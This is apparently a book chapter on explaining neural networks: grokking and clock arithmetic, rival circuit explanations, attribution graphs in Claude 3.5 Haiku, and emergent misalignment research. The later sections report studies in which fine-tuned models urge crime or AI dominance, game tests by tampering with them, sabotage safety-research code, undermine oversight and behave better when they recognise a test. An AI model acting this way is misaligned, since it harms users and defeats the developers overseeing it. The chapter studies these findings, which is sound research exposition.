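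## A small neural network trained to add with remainders

Jonas and Kording had complete data on a chip, but none of their analyses revealed how it worked. Researchers who study a small artificial neural network have equally complete data. No designer can tell them what procedure the network uses, but in one case they worked it out.

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a common design, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input. To train a network, a computer compares the network's answers with the correct ones, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times. People choose the examples and the training rule, but nobody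 writes the procedure that the finished network follows.

The network's task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and the hours start over after 12. The modulus is the number of positions on the dial.

### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. Their network was a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights, a tiny version of the design behind large language models. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

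The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums outside the training set, so it had only memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on these other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

By studying the weights, the team worked out a procedure with three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle, so that a number's place on the dial becomes a rotation. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
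2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The right answer scores highest, because the difference is zero and the cosine of zero is 1.

Step 2 relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

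On a twelve-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. Then

cos(210° + 240°) ≈ (−0.87)(−0.50) − (−0.50)(−0.87) = 0

sin(210° + 240°) ≈ (−0.50)(−0.50) + (−0.87)(−0.87) ≈ 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. No step has to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same position on the clock. In step 3, the answer 3 scores 1, 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

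With 113 positions on a circle, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart, so the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once. Moving one place along the dial turns these circles by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, and the answer one place higher scores about −2.

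### How the team checked

The first evidence was a pattern in the weights that turn numbers into activations. These weights could have contained waves of 56 frequencies, but only six were more than negligible, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five. A formula built from those five explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

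The team then intervened on the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| None | It is 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | It rises by 3 per cent |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the output | It rises significantly |
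| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | It falls by 70 per cent |
| Remove the neurons' activity at the five frequencies | It rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

These interventions were more informative than those on the games chip, because Jonas and Kording had no prior account of what each transistor did. Nanda and colleagues had an account that specified which parts of the network's activity mattered. Removing the other parts improved the network's performance. If it had hurt performance, that would have been evidence against their account.

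### Four questions about one network

| Question | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| Why did it answer 17 to 60 + 70, rather than 18? | The weights, which gave 17 the higher score |
| How does it add? | The procedure, which adds angles |
| Why did it generalise late, rather than at once? | The training rule and the number of examples |
| Why do rotations suit this task? | The structure of addition on a dial |

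Someone who knows every weight can answer the question about 17 and 18 by running the calculation. The weights also determine the network's procedure, but reading a list of 227,000 numbers doesn't reveal it. Although Nanda's team had the complete list from the start, they had to think of looking for waves before they could see that the network was using angles. They report that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

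The final weights are even less help in explaining why generalisation came late, because two networks could in principle end up with identical weights even if one had generalised early and the other late. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked at copies of the network from different stages of training. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, its answers to the training sums depended more and more on the five frequencies, while its performance on the other sums hardly changed. That performance jumped afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. So the rotation procedure had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before any test of the network's answers would have revealed it.

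That describes what happened inside the network. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why it happened by looking at which solutions training favours. The training rule included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, so a solution that needs large weights is harder to maintain. Memorising needs larger weights with every extra sum, but a general procedure needs the same weights however many sums there are. To use invented numbers, if memorising needs one unit of weight for every 50 sums and the general procedure needs 20 units in total, the general procedure needs less weight once there are more than 1,000 sums. The network memorises first because it learns to do that faster, and weight decay then favours the solution that needs less weight.

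The best evidence for this account is that it led to the discovery of two new effects. If a network that has generalised continues training on a small enough subset of the sums, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, so the network should stop generalising. When this was tested, accuracy on other sums fell from perfect to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect how small the subset had to be, as the theory also predicted. The second effect is partial generalisation, which should occur when the two solutions are about equally efficient. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six ended up generalising only partly.

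Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen late generalisation without weight decay, though it happens more slowly. They suspect that some other effect of training also favours the general solution. They also don't know why that solution takes longer to learn. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents their account and adds that researchers can produce or remove the delay by changing the size of the initial weights.

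Rotations suit the task because addition with remainders also goes round in a circle. Adding 1 to a number 113 times brings it back to where it started, and so does turning it 113 times by 1/113 of a circle. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that certain simplified networks must use such waves if training maximizes the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. For other mathematical operations, the same principle leads to different features that match each operation's structure. Inspecting one network's weights couldn't have shown this, because the rotations might have been a quirk of that network.

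But a network can solve the task without a neat circular layout. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many transformers to add on a dial with 59 positions. Of the one-layer networks that got every sum right, only 34 per cent passed a strict test for circular layouts, and in deeper networks only 6 to 12 per cent did. The structure of the task therefore explains why rotations work, but doesn't fully explain why training finds them. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) described that as an open problem, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses it.

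### Clocks and pizzas

Even networks with circular layouts may add in different ways. Zhong and colleagues report a second procedure, the Pizza, alongside the one Nanda's team found, which they call the Clock. A Pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoints of all the pairs of numbers that add up to 3 lie on one straight line through the centre. Here are four of those pairs, on a dial with a radius of 1.

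| Pair | Direction of the halfway point | Its distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | Midway between 7 and 8 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 2 | Midway between 1 and 2 | 0.97 |
| 12 and 3 | Midway between 1 and 2 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 5 | Midway between 7 and 8 | 0.26 |

The two directions in the table are opposite each other, so they form a single line through the centre of the dial. Every other answer also has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is on. This fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

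This weakness makes it possible to tell the procedures apart. If w is the angle of one step, the score for an answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance in the table's last column. A Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should therefore be less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle. In one of the two networks that Zhong's team examined most closely, confidence depended strongly on this distance. When the team kept only one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in that network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. With three circles, that network got 91 per cent of sums right, while the other network got all of them right.

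The two networks had the same task but different architectures. The Clock has to multiply one input by the other, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, each of which two ordinary neurons can compute. As the team turned attention up from zero to full strength, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, though some seemed to use a mixture of the two.

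So far, the networks are like the barn owls and gerbils that locate sounds by different methods. Nobody can tell from correct answers alone which procedure a network uses, but each network may still use only one.

Researchers disagree about whether the two procedures are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one method, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. On a twelve-hour dial, the theorem means that you can identify an hour from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. For example, only 3 o'clock leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. A prime number such as 59 can't be split up like this, but each circle in a network can still narrow the answer to a group of likely candidates, and several circles together leave only one.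 The team compares this to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. If they are right, the Clock and the Pizza differ only at a more detailed level of description.

In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further. They examined the signals entering the neurons in the example networks that Zhong's team had published. The signals in the supposed Clock network should have formed a ring, but they filled a disc, as in the Pizza network. After comparing hundreds of other networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

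The evidence about the disc is strong because it comes partly from Zhong's own networks, though the two papers share most of their authors and so aren't independent. Much of Nanda's account holds either way, since everyone involved agrees that these networks put numbers on circles and give the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total. They disagree about the steps in between. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still cited the Pizza as evidence that one task can have several solutions.

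As with the two payroll machines, part of the dispute depends on which contrast we want to explain. A shared method would explain why both of Zhong's networks add correctly, but not why one did worse than the other with only three circles. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the similar formal point that an interpretation depends on how much detail it keeps, so one network always has several, including the trivial one that keeps everything.

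### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Explanations with different amounts of detail can all be true. It is more troubling if two explanations at the same level contradict each other but both pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The team applied two standard methods from mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

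The first method looks for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interprets its neurons as logic gates. The team found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second method starts with a proposed arrangement of gates and looks for neurons whose activity matches it. To test a match, researchers change that activity and see whether the output changes as the arrangement predicts. The team tried only two arrangements and found 159 perfect matches.

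The median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one interpretation by the first method.

Some of this excess comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. A network copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher removes either place, the other still gives the right output, so both circuits pass the test. Choosing the smaller one doesn't help because they are the same size. But she can also keep the whole network, give it an input of 0 and set A to 1 by hand, then do the same with B. The output becomes 1 both times, so the one correct account includes both places.

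Describing neurons as logic gates may also contribute to the disagreement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, a half when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count a half as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count it as "off", it is an AND gate. Both readings can be consistent with the rest of the circuit, even though nobody disputes the activations. Computer engineers prevent this ambiguity by keeping voltages away from the middle of the range, but training doesn't do the same for a network's activations. A neuron like this one may not be a logic gate at all, in which case it would be a mistake to argue over which gate it is.

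This can't account for everything, because the second method already used interventions and still found 159 matches. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of a network's activity, including the parts it leaves out. They are unsure whether any test would leave exactly one explanation, and point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

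They also ask whether having a single explanation matters. Any explanation that predicts correctly may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what a network will do. A single explanation matters more to someone who wants to change the network. In the example with two copies, an engineer who believed that A alone produced the output might delete A to keep the output at 0, but nothing would change. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the rival circuits it studied were not functionally interchangeable, so a researcher's choice between them could matter.

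We should therefore test whether each level has a single correct account, rather than assume it does. Evidence can decide between two rival explanations only if someone has found an intervention for which they predict different results. Nanda's account did well because it made risky predictions about what the network could do without. But the tests of those predictions mainly checked which frequencies the network used and what it finally did with them, which may be why they didn't settle how it combined the two angles.

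These were all small networks, and Méloux's were far smaller than Nanda's. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the problem should persist in large language models, because their outputs are sums of many small contributions, and quite different sets of contributions can have almost the same total. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured the problem in language models from three families by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The researchers also reached completely different conclusions about the same neurons depending on whether they disabled a neuron by setting its activation to zero or by replacing it with a value from another input.

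## Why a large language model does what it does

A large language model has much the same design as the network that adds on a dial, but it has billions of weights rather than 227,000. In the main part of its training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Its developer then trains it further, with examples and rewards, to answer people as a helpful assistant. As with the small network, nobody wrote the procedures that the model uses to add numbers, write poems or correct computer programs.

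Researchers explain what these models do at five main levels.

| Level | What an explanation cites | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in the calculation | Why did the token "95" get exactly this score? |
| Features and circuits | Directions in the model's activity, and how they affect one another | Why did it answer Austin rather than Sacramento? |
| Procedure | The steps from the input to the answer | How does it add 36 and 59? |
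| Persona or aims | The character its answers fit, or the goals they seem to serve | Why did it suggest robbing a bank rather than looking for work? |
| Training data and objective | The texts and rewards that shaped it | Why does it count 30 letters more reliably than 29? |

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, sort explanations of a model's behaviour by Marr's three levels. They put the training objective at the top because it defines the problem that the model learned to solve. It is also the part people understand best, since they wrote it. In 2024 Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned from the objective, without looking inside the model, that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. They found that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly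 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 letters, but only 17 per cent when there were 29. People presumably write "30" more often than "29".

But the objective doesn't explain how GPT-4 counted. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) separates the training process from the trained model, which has its own representations and procedures. An explanation by training describes how the model came to be, while explanations at the other four levels describe the model as it is now. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur Marr's distinction between procedure and hardware, because the same weights store the procedure and carry it out.

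### Dennett's three stances

Explanations by persona or aims are the most controversial of the five. Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of explanations of this kind. In a 1971 paper, he used the example of a chess-playing computer to describe three stances that someone can take to predict its next move:

- in the physical stance, someone works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of physics;
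- in the design stance, they assume that the machine works as its designers intended, and work out the move from its program;
- in the intentional stance, they treat the machine as if it had beliefs and aims, and expect it to make a sensible move given both.

People who play against a strong chess program take the intentional stance. They can't follow its circuits or its code, but they can predict that it will move its queen out of danger. The design stance takes less work than the physical stance, but it gives wrong predictions when a part breaks. The intentional stance takes even less work, but it can fail both when a part breaks and when a bug makes the program play badly.

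Explaining a language model by its weights is closest to Dennett's physical stance, although the same weights can run on different chips. Explaining it by features, circuits and procedures uses the design stance, even though training produced the design. Explaining it by persona or aims uses the intentional stance. Training data and objectives don't fit any of the stances, because they explain how the model came about, while Dennett was describing ways to predict what a thing will do.

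Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and aims if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does, and that no further fact about its insides is needed. He accepted that even a thermostat has a few simple beliefs. His critics think this sets the standard far too low.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produced individual answers. The model's neurons were hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For each prompt, they drew a graph showing which features strengthened or weakened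 others, leaving out those that hardly affected the answer. They then changed some of the features inside the original model to see whether its output changed as expected from the graph.

The team asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas had activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had at least partly worked out the state first, though the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

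When the team gave the model the sum 36 + 59, they found two main paths that ran in parallel.

| | Rough path | Exact path |
|---|---|---|
| What it uses from the two numbers | One is near 36 and the other is near 60 | One ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 |
| What it produces | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The two results together determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The exact path amounts to addition on a dial with ten positions, where moving nine places past 6 gives 5. The features on this path act like a memorised table of one-digit sums.

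The team also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it isn't the one the team had found in the model. To check whether the model had used a different method when the question was in words, the team traced that version too and found the same features.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, where people describe carrying, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced correct sums. Each question therefore needs a different level of explanation. The exact path explains why the model answered 95 rather than 96, the rough path explains why it answered 95 rather than 85, and the training data explain why it claimed to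 have carried the 1.

The best evidence for the one-digit table comes from text with no plus sign. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active here too. When the team replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

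The team says that this kind of tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They chose their published examples from these successes. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, and nobody can interpret the part it misses. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why information moved from one word to another. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to work by changing attention, so the graph couldn't show it.

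### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Tracing a sum explains one answer at a time, but another discovery from 2025 requires explaining a change in a model's answers on many subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise harmful. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

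The team called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it didn't occur in two control groups. One control used secure code. The other used insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect without training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, such as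 telling people never to see a doctor.

These comparisons support an explanation by training data. The data explain why one copy of GPT-4o recommends crime and another doesn't, since the first was trained on bad advice. Later training can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and trained it on 200 harmless examples, and the misalignment disappeared. But the data don't explain why bad advice about cars led to bad advice about money, because none of the examples were about money.

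### A persona inside the model

To answer that question, Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into features. It gave them 2.1 million features, and they proceeded in four steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 or so that had increased the most.
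2. They added each of these features to the activity of the original GPT-4o, to see whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.
4. They interpreted each of the ten by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

The most effective feature seemed to represent a toxic persona. It was active in every misaligned model the team examined, whatever the subject of the bad advice, and in some cases its activity indicated misalignment before the team could detect any in the model's answers. So the persona, like the spacing of the digits in a limb bud, is a single quantity through which many different causes act. This explains why training on bad car advice and training on insecure code lead to similar answers about money.

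Reinforcement learning provides further evidence. In this method, a model gets a score for each answer instead of an example answer to copy. Wang's team rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, and it became misaligned too. A score carries very little information, so it could hardly have taught the model a new character. More likely, the model had already learned the character from the original training text, and the scores made it more active. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

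The team selected the ten features because they had the right effect, which weakens this evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reduces this problem by identifying the persona before any misalignment training. It then tests whether the persona is enough to cause misalignment, using random directions in the model's activity as a control. It concludes that fine-tuning uses a persona the model already had. A persona identified before training is better evidence of a cause than a feature found afterwards, which could just describe the misalignment.

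A rival explanation is that fine-tuning removes a model's safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, about 7 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned, in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, since this version had none to lose. Under reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training ended up substantially more misaligned than models with it.

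None of this explains why the change is so broad. Fine-tuning could have produced a model that gave bad advice only about cars. In 2026 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argued that the general change is easier to learn than the narrow one, because it fits the training examples with a smaller change to the weights. Varma and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why a small network switches from memorising sums to using a general procedure. Soligo and Turner's explanation is at the level of the training rule. It fits well with the idea that the persona already existed, since strengthening something the model already has should take less change than building something new.

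### What the training implied

Persona features also don't explain why training on insecure code requested for a security class had no such effect. The code was insecure in both cases, but only a careless or malicious programmer would give it to someone who hadn't asked for it. This suggests the effect of training depends on what an act implies about the character of whoever does it.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea on reward hacking, in which a model collects a reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests its program has to pass. The team gave a model documents that described such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. When it learned to use them, it also became misaligned in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the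 time.

MacDiarmid's team then repeated the training with a short addition to the instructions, telling the model that hacking was acceptable here. The model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75 to 90 per cent lower. Since the model hacked about as much as before, hacking alone can't explain the difference. The team thinks that hacking against the developers' wishes resembles other bad behaviour in the model's original training text, and that permission removes the resemblance.

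| What researchers changed | Result | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on secure instead of insecure code | No broad misalignment | Training data |
| Added 200 harmless examples afterwards | Misalignment disappeared | Training data |
| Strengthened the persona feature in the original GPT-4o | Misaligned answers | Persona |
| Weakened it in the fine-tuned models | Less misalignment | Persona |
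| Had the user ask for insecure code for a class | No broad misalignment | What the act implied |
| Gave permission for reward hacking | 75 to 90 per cent less misalignment | What the act implied |

The results in the last two rows can also be explained without mentioning character. When an instruction permits hacking, the model can fit the training examples by learning to follow that instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves without the instruction. Bad behaviour could then return whenever a prompt resembles the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment in this way, so that it appears only in certain contexts. In February 2026 Maxime Riché and a co-author argued that the same problem confounds experiments that give permission during training. A model that passes the usual tests may therefore have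 changed less than it seems.

Researchers also disagree about how much reward hacking affects a model's other behavior. Wang and colleagues found that it made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The two teams used different models and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

The explanations by data, by persona and by implication are compatible, and someone who wants to prevent misalignment needs to know how they fit together. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) connects the first two by using persona features to trace misalignment back to the training data.

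### Should researchers start from the top or the bottom?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of mechanistic interpretability, in which he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that researchers should start with a model's high-level characteristics and work down, instead of starting with neurons and circuits.

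Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Language models are also complex systems with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts, so by analogy it is reasonable to start by explaining them without tracing every circuit. But engineers can ignore the molecules in air only when the Knudsen number is low enough, and nobody has a similar number for judging when it is safe to ignore the circuits in a language model.

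Their next argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and at least a billion times smaller. If so short a description could capture what the model does, they say, the model itself could probably have been far simpler. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

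This is a strong argument against explaining everything a model does at once, but a much weaker one against answering a single contrast question, because that answer needs to include only what makes a difference. Two short paths explain why Haiku answered 95 rather than 85, whatever else its weights contain. But someone who asks whether a model is safe is asking about every prompt it might receive, including ones nobody has tried. Lindsey and colleagues concede much of this, saying that if their methods found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence of its safety.

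Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2020 researchers found that some saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image a network relies on, barely changed when parts of the network were replaced with random numbers. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, does one task. The components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests.

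Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks, who helped to develop this approach, says it can make models more honest or remove dangerous knowledge. The case against the alternatives looks less clear after Wang's study, which came out the following month. Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder to find the toxic persona, which is the sort of high-level characteristic that Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study.

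Defenders of mechanistic work can also point out that it makes testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They want the field's explanations to be causal and falsifiable. The experiment with *Polymer* meets that standard, since swapping the features might have left the year unchanged. But an explanation that passes such a test may not be the only one, as the many circuits in small networks show.

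Neel Nanda, whose team worked out how a network does clock arithmetic, has moved away from trying to understand whole models. He thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the new approach of his group at Google DeepMind. Researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. They develop more complicated methods only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where the simple method of strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity worked better than complex ones.

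The pragmatic approach lets success at a task decide the level, much as investigators find a computer fault by changing one thing at a time. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge every method against simple baselines, they will drop work that explains a model without improving a score. This objection is worth taking seriously, because Jonas and Kording could reliably stop Donkey Kong by disabling transistors without learning how the game worked. But in large models, researchers can easily mistake a plausible story for an explanation, and a task with a measurable result gives them a way to check. The pragmatic approach is therefore a good way to choose a level for someone who wants to detect or change a behaviour, but it is less suitable for someone who wants to know how the behaviour comes about.

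### Words that a model is ready to say

A method from July 2026 doesn't fit neatly on either side of this dispute. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like other such models, it processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds to the activity that the next one receives. To find out which words the activity at one layer tends to lead to, they calculated

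J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

J measures how much a small change at this layer changes the activity at the end of the model, for the current token and later ones. They took the average over 1,000 pieces of text, because in a single text a concept may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text. If h is the activity at the layer and W is the model's own rule for turning final activity into a score for each word, then, apart from a rescaling step,

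word scores = W × J × h

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the copying, "nine" scored highly in the later layers, and "seven" did in the layers after those. Neither word was in the prompt or the output. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered, and when they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

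They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part that these word directions capture and the rest. The word part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. When they swapped in another concept's word part, that concept moved into the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. So a small part of the activity accounts for most of what the model can report.

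The rest of the activity still matters for other questions. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe an experiment with a passage in Spanish. When Gurnee's team swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French. Asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it answered "Bonjour". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" explains why the model called the passage Spanish, but not why it wrote in Spanish, even though both seem to depend on the same piece of knowledge.

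Nanda, who also contributed to the commentary, reproduced the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the evidence for this kind of working memory compelling. He points out that the method finds the variables a model uses, not the procedures that compute them. It could show that a model had reached "nine" on the way to "seven", but not how it squared 3. He expects it to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. For example, it can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens, though the team has begun to extend it to phrases.

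### Whether talk of aims claims too much

Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that had been trained to write malicious code. Many researchers think this is not enough to say that the model intended to deceive someone, because a model trained on human writing will produce a schemer's words whenever they fit the text, just as it can produce a pirate's. In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two co-authors suggested saying that a chatbot plays the role of a character. People can then predict its answers from the character's aims without claiming that the model has aims of its own.

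The label "persona" also needs care. Researchers choose it after reading the texts that activate a feature, and a feature that seems to represent villains could instead represent the style in which people write about them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* includes a test meant to separate persona from style, because earlier work had found them entangled. Experiments that remove a concept can also mislead. Gurnee's team found that some models behaved worse when the team removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the models had behaved well partly because they recognised a test. Nanda mentions a more mundane possibility, that removing a word's direction mainly stops the model from writing that word, which then changes the rest of its answer.

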